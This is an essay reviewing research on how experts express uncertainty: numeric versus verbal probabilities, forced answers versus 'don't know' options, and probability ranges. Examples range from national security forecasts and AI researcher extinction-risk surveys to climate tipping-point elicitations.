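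A later experiment in *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect* (Windschitl and Wells, 1998) illustrates their point. It asked people to imagine holding 21 of the 88 tickets in a raffle, a 23.9% chance of winning. In one version, five other guests held between 12 and 15 tickets each. In the other, one guest held 52 and the other four held between 2 and 6 each. The chance of winning is the same in both, but the second version feels worse because one rival is so far ahead.

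Ninety-six people answered on an 11-point scale of phrases from "impossible" to "certain". They averaged 6.1 out of 10 when the rivals were evenly matched and 5.3 when one was far ahead, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Another 96 people answered in percentages, in steps of ten. They averaged 33% and 31% in the same two situations, a difference of 0.11 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

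The two shifts differ by 0.6 of a scale point, which could also be chance with groups this small, so the raffle alone does not show that the format mattered. Other experiments make an effect of format more likely. In the same paper, the distribution of rival outcomes also affected people's concern and choices but hardly changed their probability estimates. *Contingent Approaches to Making Likelihood Judgments about Polychotomous Cases* (Windschitl and Krizan, 2005) reports two more raffle experiments, in which people relied more on comparisons with their rivals when they answered on non-numerical scales.

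In a raffle the numerical answer is clearly better, because the distribution of the other tickets doesn't affect the chance of winning. Asking for a percentage probably helped by prompting people to think about the total number of tickets. An expert judging an unprecedented event has no comparable total to work from, and may deliberately reason from whatever comparison is at hand. Windschitl (2003), in *Measuring and Conceptualizing Perceptions of Vulnerability/Likelihood*, describes a study in which people estimated the chance that someone who smokes half a pack a day will die of lung cancer. Their answers, which Windschitl calls "temporary constructions", changed substantially depending on whether the previous question was about non-smokers or people who smoke two packs a day.

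Windschitl proposes that people have both a belief about the objective probability of an event and a gut feeling about whether it will happen. For example, someone can be afraid of flying while knowing that driving is more dangerous. If people use percentages to express the belief and phrases to express the feeling, one can't be translated into the other, and an expert who says "2%, but it worries me a lot" is not contradicting themselves.

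Stating a number does not seem to change what people do afterwards. In *Investigating people's uncertainty without changing it*, Windschitl (1996) had some participants give a number, others a verbal estimate and others no estimate before they made a judgement, a decision or a bet. He predicted that those who gave a number would behave differently, but five experiments did not provide the expected support. Asking for a number may therefore affect little beyond the answer to that question.

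### The national security experiments

None of the studies above tested people whose work involves judging uncertain events, but *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) did. Its participants were 208 national security officials from an advanced military education programme, three quarters of them military officers, and 1,561 online workers. Each person was randomly assigned to answer either in percentages or by choosing one of seven phrases, from "remote" through "even chance" to "almost certain". Thirty of the 35 questions had answers that were already known, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. The other five were forecasts, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would be killed or leave Syria within six months.

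More than 95% of the officials who received the survey responded, so people who disliked numbers had not opted out, as they can with a forecasting tournament. But nobody measured which officials were reluctant to give numbers, and the verbal group also had to choose from a fixed list.

For each question, the researchers averaged the percentages that fell within each phrase's range. They scored both the phrase and those percentages as that average, so that nobody gained or lost by being more precise. The officials who used numbers had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases. The gap among online workers was 11%.

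The numbers were worse because they were too extreme. The officials' percentages were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for the phrases, and for online workers the figures were 29 and 22. The gap in accuracy disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the greater harm that confident answers did to accuracy in the numerical group. They had suggested beforehand that someone who is nearly sure may start at 100% and come down to 95% or 90%, but if they have to pick a phrase they may choose "very likely", which by the official US definition covers probabilities as low as 80%.

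Friedman and colleagues found that the gap came mostly from weak performers. Leaving out the worst-scoring quarter of each sample reduced it to 5% among officials and 3% among online workers, and there was no significant gap among people who scored better than the median. They infer that training or more effort would remove much of the bias. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they identified weak performers by their scores in the same experiment. If using numbers lowers people's scores, a larger share of the people who used numbers will fall in the bottom quarter, and removing that quarter will shrink the gap even if using numbers harms everyone's scores equally. Testing skill before the experiment would have avoided this problem.

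Part of the gap may also come from how people understood the phrases. The seven phrases divided the scale equally, so "remote" covered 0% to 14% and "very unlikely" covered the next seventh. An earlier review that the researchers consulted put the ordinary meaning of "very unlikely" at about 8%. An official who believed 8% and chose "very unlikely" would therefore have been scored as if they had said roughly 20%. If people are generally overconfident, this accidental caution would improve the verbal group's scores. When the researchers used the ordinary meanings instead, the gap fell to 6% among officials and 4% among online workers. The gap was still statistically significant, so the scoring probably does not explain all of it.

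Friedman and colleagues think their results overstate the problem for professional analysts, who have more training and stronger reasons to be careful. They point to a study of real intelligence estimates in which the analysts were underconfident overall. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a later study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved performance. An unpractised expert's first number may therefore be a poor guide to how well they could do with a little preparation.

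### What the number preserves

The best argument for requiring numbers is that forecasters leave out information they have when they use words. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in US government forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts came from 1,832 people and covered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

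The researchers first calculated the Brier score of the original percentages. Then they divided the scale into bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, as if the forecaster had used a vaguer expression. Finally, they calculated how much worse the rounded forecasts scored. Phrases such as "we judge" convey only that something is more likely than not, which amounts to two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence amount to three bins. The official US scale has seven phrases, with narrow bins at the ends. A forecast of 2% becomes 25% with two bins, about 17% with three and 3% on the official scale.

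The table shows the average percentage by which rounding worsened the Brier score.

| Forecasters | Official seven phrases | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

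Even untrained people working alone had information that the coarsest categories discarded. The superforecasters' median loss with two bins was 142%, which is severe, although the percentage is so large partly because their original scores were so good that a small absolute loss is a large relative one. Practice, teamwork and an hour of training predicted how finely someone could usefully divide the scale, but numeracy and education did not once the researchers allowed for forecasting skill. An expert who says "I'm not a numbers person" may therefore be wrong to think that this disqualifies them.

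The participants were volunteers who knew that the organisers would score them, and some had received training. They made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the results, like Samotsvety's record, provide little evidence about reluctant experts or events decades away.

Everyone in the tournament answered in numbers, so the test can measure what is lost when people think in numbers and then report coarsely, but not whether thinking in numbers helped them in the first place. The experiment with the officials did vary the format, but its scoring was designed to remove any advantage from finer detail. Together, the two studies suggest that seven well-defined phrases may suit unpractised people at least as well as percentages, while skilled forecasters should use numbers.

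The rounding test found a loss of only 0.7% with the official seven phrases, but it assumes that writers and readers all attach the same range to each phrase, which they do not. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* describes an exercise in which members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board put numbers on words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that they would call "likely" varied between members by a factor of about 10,000. Since no probability can exceed 1, at least one member must have been willing to call a chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 "likely". The highest probability that they would call "not likely" varied by a factor of more than 100,000. The ranges for the two terms overlapped, so one member could call a risk "likely" and another "not likely" when both had the same probability in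 mind.

An official definition may not stop people from interpreting a probability word differently in different contexts. US weather forecasters may use "chance" for rain only when the probability is 30%, 40% or 50%. But Wallsten and Budescu report that when forecasters read the word in medical examples, they took it to mean 39% on average for a sprained ankle and 18% for a life-threatening reaction to a flu shot. People adjust their interpretation of a word to how common they think the event is, so someone who reads that a catastrophe is "likely" may take the word to mean a different probability than the writer intended.

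Misunderstandings of verbal probabilities can have serious consequences. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. In their written report, they told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as favourable, according to Friedman, Baker and colleagues. The report's author had expected readers to understand the phrase as "not too good".

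Yudkowsky complained that numbers make weak judgements look authoritative. If so, they might also encourage rash decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this by describing risky military operations in either words or percentages. Among 199 officials in a second programme, average support for a hostage rescue was 5.3 on a seven-point scale with words and 4.5 with percentages. Those who saw percentages were also more willing to wait for more information. Online workers responded similarly, although the main sample of 208 officials showed no clear difference in overall support. The result counts against the worry, but the two descriptions were not equivalent. Harm to civilians was "unlikely" in the verbal version, which people usually take to mean about 16%, but 35% in the numerical version. Officials who saw percentages may have been more cautious simply because their mission sounded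 more dangerous.

### Too extreme or too close to the middle?

The officials' percentages were too extreme, whereas participants in Enke and Graeber's experiments gave answers closer to the middle when they were unsure. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the same set of answers can show both patterns, depending on how a researcher groups them.

Suppose someone judges 200 events, of which 100 have a 20% chance of happening and 100 have an 80% chance. The person usually recognises which kind of event it is but exaggerates, saying 10% for the unlikely events and 90% for the likely ones. One time in five they are misled and give the opposite answer. For the unlikely events, their average answer is

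*0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%*

This is above the correct 20%, so the answers appear to drift toward the middle. But a researcher who looks at the 100 events that the person called 10% will find 80 unlikely events and 20 likely ones. About

*80 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.8 = 32*

of them will happen, so the person is badly overconfident. Enke and Graeber grouped answers by the correct probability, while studies of overconfidence usually group them by what people said. Wallsten and Budescu cite work by Erev and colleagues that makes a more general version of this argument, in which a single error-prone process produces both patterns.

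This removes the contradiction but does not explain why the randomly assigned officials gave more extreme answers in numbers than in phrases. Vocabulary is the most plausible reason that Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick instead found more overconfidence with words. Their participants chose and defined their own phrases. The officials had to use seven phrases whose assigned ranges did not match ordinary usage, which probably made their verbal answers look more cautious than they were. Neither experiment shows how much of the effect would remain if officials could choose and define their own words.

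Having to give a number may also push people in different directions. Some retreat to 50%, while others go to the ends of the scale. About 19% of the tournament forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. Rounding the most extreme forecasts to the midpoint of the end bin, about 7% or 93%, slightly improved the score on the typical question but worsened the average across questions. It also made superforecasters' extreme forecasts much less accurate. Whether a forecast of 2% should be taken literally or moved toward the middle therefore depends on who made it.

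Someone who sees only an expert's forced answer of 10% cannot tell whether to raise or lower it. If the expert was unsure and drifted toward 50%, their information may support a lower figure. If they were overconfident, events to which they give a 10% chance will happen more than 10% of the time.

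## What happens when people who would rather pass must answer

Almost everyone in the studies described so far was willing to answer in some form, but some experts would rather pass, as Hassabis did. Requiring them to answer changes the collected forecasts in two ways. It adds noise, because some of them know less than the experts who answer willingly. It also makes the forecasts more representative of expert opinion by including people who would have passed because they see the matter differently.

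Suppose that seven out of ten researchers put a risk at 10% and the other three would rather pass. If those three have no idea and type 50% when they have to answer, the average rises from 10% to 22%, though nobody has added any information about the risk. If they instead think the risk is 1% and the question is silly, forcing them to answer lowers the average to 7.3%, which summarizes the beliefs of all ten better than the voluntary average does. The median stays at 10% in both cases, so uninformed guesses don't distort it, but it also doesn't reflect the three researchers' real disagreement.

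### Answering only when sure enough

Memory research offers the clearest evidence on how much reluctant people know. In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) wanted to explain how people can give accurate reports from poor memories when they may say "I don't remember", as courtroom witnesses may. In their model, a person finds the best answer they can, judges how likely it is to be right, and gives it only if that probability reaches a threshold. The threshold rises when mistakes have worse consequences, and it is zero when the questioner requires an answer to every question.

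In one of their simulations, a person has a best answer to each of 110 questions. The person is 0% sure of ten answers, 10% sure of another ten, and so on up to 100%. The person is also perfectly calibrated, so three of the ten answers held with 30% confidence are right.

| Rule | Answers given | Right answers | Share of given answers that are right | Right answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
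| Answer everything | 110 | 55 | 50% | 50% |
| Answer if at least 50% sure | 60 | 45 | 75% | 41% |
| Answer if at least 80% sure | 30 | 27 | 90% | 25% |

Forcing a person who would normally answer only when at least 50% sure produces 50 more answers, 10 right and 40 wrong. That may be worthwhile for someone who needs an answer to every question, but it is bad for someone who will act on a single answer and cannot tell whether it is right.

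The size of the loss depends on how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. If their confidence were unrelated to accuracy, half of the answers they gave would be right at any confidence threshold, so skipping questions wouldn't improve accuracy. If they could always tell, skipping would remove every wrong answer and no right ones.

People were fairly good at telling which of their answers were right. Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students at the University of Haifa a general-knowledge test of 60 questions. Some students had to produce their own answers, and others chose from five options. Everyone first had to answer every question and say how likely each answer was to be right. They then retook the test and could skip questions. Some students earned one shekel for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, while others lost ten for a wrong answer.

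Students who produced their own answers got 47% of the questions right when they had to answer them all. When they could skip questions and a mistake cost one shekel, 76% of the answers they gave were right, but they answered only 38% of all the questions correctly. When a mistake cost ten shekels, 88% of the answers given were right. On average, students had been 89% sure of the answers they gave on the second test and 29% sure of those they withheld.

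Students still knew something about the questions they passed on. In the multiple-choice version, the averages imply that about a third of the answers they withheld under the one-shekel penalty were right, compared with a fifth for blind guessing. A student with a one-in-three chance of being right is sensible to pass when a mistake costs as much as a right answer earns, but an analyst who wanted information would have preferred an answer. Similarly, an expert who expects journalists to repeat a wrong forecast for years may pass on a question they know a good deal about.

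These results do not carry over directly to forecasts. A student who has to name the first emperor of Rome gives a guess that looks like a confident answer, while a forecaster can show doubt by adjusting their percentage. Forcing an answer should therefore do less harm when the answer is a probability, to the extent that people's percentages reflect their uncertainty. The students had also learned from years of feedback which kinds of things they knew. Experts have no such feedback on catastrophes, so those who volunteer a figure may know no more than those who pass.

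### Crowds that choose their questions

A survey usually pools many people's answers, which can cancel out individual errors. *Metacognitively Wise Crowds* (Bennett, Benjamin, Mistry and Steyvers, 2020) reports experiments on whether a crowd does better when its members choose which questions to answer. Online workers answered general-knowledge questions with two options each. In the first experiment, 166 people saw either 100 fairly easy questions or 100 hard ones. The researchers randomly assigned some people to choose which 25 to answer and others to answer 25 picked at random. A second experiment, with 118 people, used the easy questions again and added a third group who could answer as many as they liked.

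The table compares people who answered assigned questions with people who chose which ones to answer. The middle column weights every question equally, and the last shows how often the majority was right.

| Experiment | Average person's accuracy, assigned / chosen | Share of answers right on the average question, assigned / chosen | Majority right, assigned / chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, easy, choose 25 | 67% / 86% | 67% / 79% | 73% / 82.5% |
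| First, hard, choose 25 | 49% / 54% | 49% / 57% | 46% / 58.5% |
| Second, easy, choose 25 | 69% / 84% | 69% / 74% | 78.5% / 76% |
| Second, easy, choose any number | 69% / 83% | 69% / 76% | 78.5% / 82% |

The gap in personal accuracy exaggerates the benefit of choice, because people mostly chose the easier questions. Weighting every question equally cuts the gap on the first easy set from 19 points to 12. The benefit to the majority verdict is less certain. It was fairly clear for the hard questions, but in the second experiment the evidence favoured no difference. This would make sense if uninformed people split evenly between the two options, because their guesses would largely cancel out. Forcing people to answer may make individual answers much less accurate on average but the majority verdict only slightly less so.

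Having people pick exactly 25 questions also left seven of the easy ones unanswered in each experiment. People who could answer as many as they liked answered 44 on average, and together they covered every question.

A survey that requires an answer to every question may still be able to capture the information that passing would have provided, if it also asks people how hard they found each question. Everyone in these experiments, including the people with assigned questions, gave such ratings. When Bennett and colleagues kept only the assigned answers that people had rated as easy, the smaller crowd did better than the full one. Analysts can use the ratings to give less weight to answers from people who would have liked to pass.

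People in forecasting tournaments usually choose which events to forecast. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, built a statistical model that estimates ability from these choices as well as from the forecasts themselves. The model could do this because good forecasters tend to choose more questions than bad ones. Someone who passes often in a tournament is therefore, on average, a somewhat worse forecaster. But tournament players are volunteers, so this is a weak reason to doubt an eminent scientist who refuses to give a figure for the risk of extinction.

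Bennett also describes an attempt to restrict choice in a geopolitical forecasting competition. For the first seven weeks, members of one team could forecast any open question, and 54% of their forecasts went to a quarter of the 111 questions then available. After that, anyone who wanted a new question had to pick from the ten with the fewest forecasters. A comparison group had no such limit.

During the weeks of free choice, the team's pooled forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.389, worse than the comparison group's 0.349. After the change, the team scored 0.319, better than the comparison group's 0.345. Restricting choice appeared to help, contrary to the trivia experiments, but the questions differed between the two periods and the statistical test gave no clear evidence for or against an effect. If the improvement was real, one plausible reason is that the competition encouraged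 forecasters to do research. Someone who knows nothing about an election in another country can spend an hour reading about it, which most people wouldn't do to answer a required question in a web survey.

### When "no opinion" hides an opinion

Opinion pollsters have argued for decades about whether to offer a "no opinion" or "don't know" option. Supporters have traditionally argued that people without an opinion will otherwise invent one. Critics argue that the option tempts people to "satisfice", or settle for an easy, acceptable answer when a better one would take effort. *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (Krosnick et al., 2002) examined nine experiments from three household surveys. The option appealed most to people with the weakest cognitive skills, as measured by education. Offering it reduced the number of usable answers without improving the rest, which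 suggests that some people who chose it had opinions they could have worked out and reported.

Others may know their opinion but prefer to hide it. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) cites research by Berinsky which found that a "don't know" option lets people avoid giving socially unacceptable answers on issues such as racial integration. AI researchers whose figure would look oddly high or low to their colleagues have a similar reason to pass. When such people pass, the results lose particular opinions rather than the guesses that uninformed people would mostly have given.

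The experiments that Krosnick and colleagues analysed used interviews from around 1990. In 2022, Elkjær and Wlezien ran a new online test that asked 4,810 Americans about eight policies, including the minimum wage, the estate tax and border security. They randomly assigned respondents to conditions, half of which included a "don't know" option. Everyone could skip questions, so even people without the option were not strictly forced to answer.

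The "don't know" option mattered mainly for people who knew little about politics and for issues that get little attention. Where it changed the estimated level of public support, it generally did so by one to three percentage points. People who had the option but gave an opinion anyway were surer of their answers than people who did not have it, as one would expect if unsure people had chosen "don't know". The researchers also asked respondents to answer three of the questions again in the other format. One person, who had first answered "don't know" about the estate tax and then found the option missing, wrote to the researchers that their second answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

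A shift of one to three points sounds reassuring, but the same amount of guessing can do much more damage to forecasts of rare events. Suppose that 60% of informed people support a policy and that a tenth of all respondents guess at random between support and opposition. Measured support is then

*0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59%*

Now suppose that informed people put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% on average and that a tenth of respondents type 50% because they have no idea. The average becomes

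*0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%*

The guessers barely affect the poll or the median risk, but they nearly double the average risk. The experiments on "no opinion" options therefore support asking reluctant people for their views, but they don't justify averaging the resulting probabilities as though everyone had thought about them equally.

### Answer rates in surveys of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks researchers when AI will reach various milestones and how likely it is to lead to very good or very bad outcomes. In 2023, AI Impacts contacted around 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part. Critics have suggested that many participants skipped the questions on extinction or abandoned the survey when they reached them.

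AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods shows that few respondents skipped questions. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, excluding demographic, free-text and follow-up questions. Even the most-skipped question, which asked how many years it would take before AI could do an AI researcher's job, had a 90% response rate. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page. Some questions had few answers because the survey showed each respondent a random selection, and critics may have mistaken this for skipping.

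The survey puts some pressure on people at the start, because they can view only three pages of questions before they have to answer something to continue. About 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any. Only the third page mentions human extinction, so AI Impacts thinks many of them probably left before seeing it. Respondents skipped some later questions, so the survey evidently did not require an answer to every one. It is more like a poll without a "don't know" button than like Koriat and Goldsmith's forced test.

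The high answer rate is good evidence that few researchers quit the survey because of the extinction questions. AI Impacts calculated that the median answer would still have been 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped those questions had been among the least worried. The answer rate reveals much less about the roughly 17,000 people who never took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most of them could not have stayed away because of the extinction questions. But that wording is enough to put off someone who thinks forecasting AI is worthless.

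In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only twelve out of tens of thousands responded. Two said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. Twelve responses are too few to estimate how common this motive is, but they confirm that it exists. In June 2026, AI Impacts still listed the results of the 2024 survey as "coming soon".

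A high answer rate also does not show that respondents hold settled beliefs. The survey asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than people. The lowest option was "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this". The next was "a little", for people who had discussed the subject a few times. Respondents who chose either option gave a median 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample.

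This is good evidence, as AI Impacts says, that the result does not come from researchers who took the survey because they were already worried. But it also shows that people will give a probability of human extinction when they have hardly considered the subject. The matching medians don't show that their answers were as well founded as everyone else's. Someone who has never thought about the risk may type 5% because it seems sensible for something unlikely but serious, while someone else may arrive at the same number after years of study.

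The survey takes about 15 minutes, which leaves little time to form a view on each question, and AI Impacts paid respondents around $50 to take part. Most people will also give a percentage simply because someone asked for one, as many did in the dementia survey even though their probabilities were imprecise. If AI researchers behave similarly, many of them could hold imprecise beliefs despite the 96% answer rate. AI Impacts says that answers to differently worded versions of a question are often inconsistent, and that readers should treat them as rough estimates.

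Researchers could measure the problem in a future survey by copying Elkjær and Wlezien's method. They could offer a random half of respondents the option "I have no settled view" on the extinction question, and ask everyone who gives a number how sure they are of it. If many people took the option and the median stayed the same, requiring an answer would mostly be adding noise. If the median moved, the people who wanted to pass would be answering differently from everyone else, and their confidence ratings would help show whether they were guessing or held a different view.

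## Letting experts answer with ranges

An expert who refuses to give a single percentage may still give a range, such as "5% to 30%". If the questioner accepts the range, nobody has to pick an arbitrary point in it. But the questioner has to know what the two ends mean, and has no simple way to reward the expert for giving an honest range instead of a very wide or very narrow one.

### Ranges for quantities and ranges for probabilities

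When Hassabis said that artificial general intelligence was two to three years away, he gave a range for a quantity, the number of years. A person can give such a range even if their probabilities are exact. For example, someone who puts the chance of arrival at exactly 10% within two years and exactly 90% within three can say "two to three years, with 80% confidence". By contrast, an answer of "5% to 30%" for the chance of a catastrophe is a range for a probability, and usually means that the person has no exact figure for that chance.

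A range for a quantity is easy to confuse with a range for a probability when the quantity is also a percentage. In *Assessment of the risk of chronic lung injury attributable to long-term ozone exposure*, researchers asked six health experts what share of children and outdoor workers would develop mild or moderate lung lesions in places with ozone levels like Southern California's. An answer of "5% to 30%" would be a range for a quantity, the share of people injured. The experts gave probabilities for different values of that share, as they might have for a length or a temperature.

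Budescu and Du (2007), in *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments*, asked participants for both kinds of range about the same stocks. Participants judged the probability that a stock would reach a certain price and gave lower and upper bounds for it. They also gave price ranges that they were 50%, 70% or 90% sure would contain the stock's future price. The 90% ranges were too narrow, the 70% ranges about right and the 50% ranges too wide. Researchers can check price ranges because the actual price falls either inside or outside them. But if someone puts the chance of reaching the target price at 20% to 40%, neither outcome shows that they were wrong. Most of the evidence that people give overconfident ranges therefore concerns quantities, and it may not apply to ranges for probabilities.

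### What the two ends mean

One way to define the ends of a probability range is by the prices at which a person would trade a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the chance is exactly 20% and cares only about the average payoff would buy the ticket at any price below 20 cents and sell it at any price above that.

Someone with a vaguer belief might buy below 5 cents, sell above 30 cents, and do neither in between. Their lower probability is 5%, the highest price at which they would buy, and their upper probability is 30%, the lowest price at which they would sell. Someone who would not trade at any price between $0 and $1 has a range of 0% to 100%, which represents complete ignorance.

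Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, point out that treating the values inside a range as more or less likely and averaging them turns the belief back into a single probability. If an expert thinks every value from 5% to 30% is equally likely to be the right one, a fair price for the ticket is the average, 17.5 cents, and the expert should buy below that price and sell above it, exactly like someone who believes 17.5%. A range differs from a single probability only if the expert is unwilling to say how likely the values inside it are relative to each other.

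The definition is clear but hard to apply. A cautious person with an exact belief may also demand a gap between the two prices, for instance because they suspect that the person offering the bet knows more than they do. And nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Kriegler's team therefore used the prices to explain what a range means, but asked experts for the ranges directly.

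### What climate experts did

Kriegler and colleagues surveyed 52 experts between October 2005 and April 2006 about tipping points, where a small change in temperature could cause a very large change in some part of the climate system. They reported mainly on five events: a near-shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation (ocean currents that carry warm water north), the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the death of at least half the Amazon rainforest, and a shift toward permanent El Niño-like conditions in the Pacific. Experts chose which events to comment on and judged each under low, medium and high warming up to 2200.

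In the questionnaire, experts first said whether the event was more or less likely to be triggered than not. They next crossed out the verbal labels, such as "unlikely", that they considered incompatible with their belief. They then gave a lower and an upper probability, with instructions to be conservative. A computer checked that the answers were consistent, and experts could revise them after seeing the compiled results.

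Nine of the 52 experts gave no probabilities, not even ranges. The table shows how the experts who commented on each event responded.

| Event | Gave probabilities | Thought probabilities were not appropriate | Did not think the event would be dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Greenland ice sheet | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Amazon rainforest | 10 | 1 | 3 |
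| El Niño | 11 | 3 | 1 |

Experts declined to answer in 17 of 81 cases, or 21%. In ten of those, they thought probabilities were inappropriate, for reasons such as inconclusive model results or an event too far in the future. In the other seven, they did not think the event would lead to dangerous climate change, a reason that has little to do with disliking numbers. There was no comparison group that had to give single percentages, so it is unclear whether allowing ranges persuaded more experts to answer.

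Among those who did answer, a third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0% to 100%. The share was 38% among people who rated their own expertise on the event most highly, so the wide ranges did not come from people answering outside their field. Similarly, in the dementia survey, more educated people were more likely to have imprecise beliefs.

Wide ranges can still be informative. Under low warming, 71% of the ranges started at zero, meaning that the expert did not rule out the event being impossible, compared with 33% under medium warming and 10% under high warming. Under high warming, most experts put the lower end of their range at 10% or more for every one of the five events, and at 50% or more for Greenland and the Amazon. A government can conclude from these lower ends that it would not be safe to ignore the Greenland ice sheet under high warming, even if the experts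 disagree about how much higher the probability is.

Kriegler's team used the lower ends of the ranges for this reason. After combining the experts' ranges cautiously, they calculated at least a 16% chance of triggering at least one of the five events under medium warming, and at least a 56% chance under high warming. The upper ends were too close to 100% to be informative.

The researchers also thought that ranges reduced a bias in the survey. Asking experts whether an ice sheet will collapse may make collapse seem more likely, but an expert who can answer "0% to 20%" can express both concern and doubt. The many zeros suggest that experts used ranges this way. Ranges don't correct for who takes part, however. Participation was voluntary, and scientists who worry about tipping points may have been more eager to join.

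### Do experts' beliefs fit single probabilities?

Experts who give wide ranges may still have exact beliefs. If a form has one box for the lower probability and another for the upper, people may enter different numbers simply because there are two boxes. In *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?*, Millner, Calel and colleagues (2013) make this criticism of Kriegler's survey and argue that researchers should test whether exact probabilities fail before asking for ranges.

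Their own test adapted a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn contains five red balls and five blue ones. Another contains ten balls that are red or blue in unknown proportions. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, which implies that they give red a 50% chance in both. Yet they would rather bet on red in the urn with known proportions. No set of exact probabilities fits all of these choices, because two bets with the same odds and the same prize should be equally attractive. This preference for known risks over unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion.

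Millner and colleagues put a version of this puzzle to 29 climate scientists. It concerned climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Each scientist first gave three values for it: one that they thought the truth had a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. Suppose that a scientist's middle value was 3°C. The test at that value then had three steps:

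1. Choose between $50 if someone draws a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls, and $50 if the ball is blue.
2. Choose between $50 if climate sensitivity is above 3°C, and $50 if it is below.
3. Choose between the bet on red and the bet on climate sensitivity being above 3°C.

A scientist who has no preference in the first two steps gives both events a 50% chance, so they should have no preference in the third step. If they prefer the urn in that step, exact probabilities do not describe their choices. The researchers ran similar tests at the 5% and 95% values and also gave the scientists Ellsberg's original puzzle.

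Five of the 29 scientists, or 17%, made choices about the climate that no exact probabilities could explain. Some may have made a mistake, or preferred the urn because someone can draw a ball today while the true climate sensitivity may stay unknown for decades. So the researchers checked whether these five had also been averse to ambiguity in Ellsberg's puzzle. Of the nine scientists who were averse to ambiguity in the puzzle, three made such choices about the climate, compared with two of the other 20.

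This is weak evidence, because a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time and would shrink by about half if one of those three scientists had chosen differently. The evidence was somewhat stronger at the 95% value, where the probability of a chance result was about 4.5%. This makes sense because scientists have less evidence about very high sensitivities than about moderate ones.

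Scientists who gave a wide range for climate sensitivity were no more likely to fail the test than those who gave a narrow one, though the sample is too small to rule out a difference. This fits the distinction between the two kinds of range, since a scientist can be very unsure how much the planet will warm and still have an exact probability for each amount.

Most of the scientists passed, so a single probability may serve many experts quite well on a familiar question. Millner's team chose one of the most studied quantities in climate science and expected to find more ambiguity about less understood ones. Experts did give very wide ranges for tipping points, which are less understood, but the two studies' methods differed too much for the comparison to show much. Forecasts of human extinction from AI concern an even less studied question.

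It is also unclear whether people who fail such tests want to be represented by a range. Millner's team cite research in which many people kept their choices after someone pointed out the contradiction, but in another study, business executives willingly corrected theirs. A patient interviewer may be more useful than a range to an expert who would change their answer on reflection.

### Vague beliefs or vague questions?

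In *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, Cooke (2014) doubts that experts need ranges for probabilities at all. Cooke, a mathematician who has spent decades studying expert judgement, writes that "if you don't know what it means, you can't be uncertain about it", and argues that some apparently deep uncertainty is really "shallow uncertainty" that comes from undefined terms and careless questions.

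His example is society's rate of pure time preference, a number that economists use in models of climate policy. It measures how much less a benefit counts merely because it comes later. There is no agreed way to measure it for a whole society, even with unlimited money and permission. An expert asked for the chance that it exceeds 1% might answer "10% to 60%". More research on the economy would not narrow that range, because the question is poorly defined, but a reader could mistake the width for doubt about the economy.

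Cooke thinks experts can state exact probabilities once the terms are clear. He treats a probability as a degree of belief, not a property of the world, so there is no unknown figure for the expert to be vague about. An interviewer can find the belief by asking which bets the expert prefers. For example, an expert might prefer a bet that the ice sheet will melt to holding 12 of 100 equally likely lottery tickets for the same prize, but prefer 13 tickets to the bet. Their probability is then between 12% and 13%, and a lottery with more tickets would narrow it further.

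This procedure works only if the expert has a preference at nearly every step. Someone with a vague belief might prefer a bet on the ice sheet to five tickets, and prefer 30 tickets to the bet, but be unable to choose at any number in between. Cooke's method assumes that this doesn't happen, so it can't test the claim by defenders of imprecise probability that it happens often.

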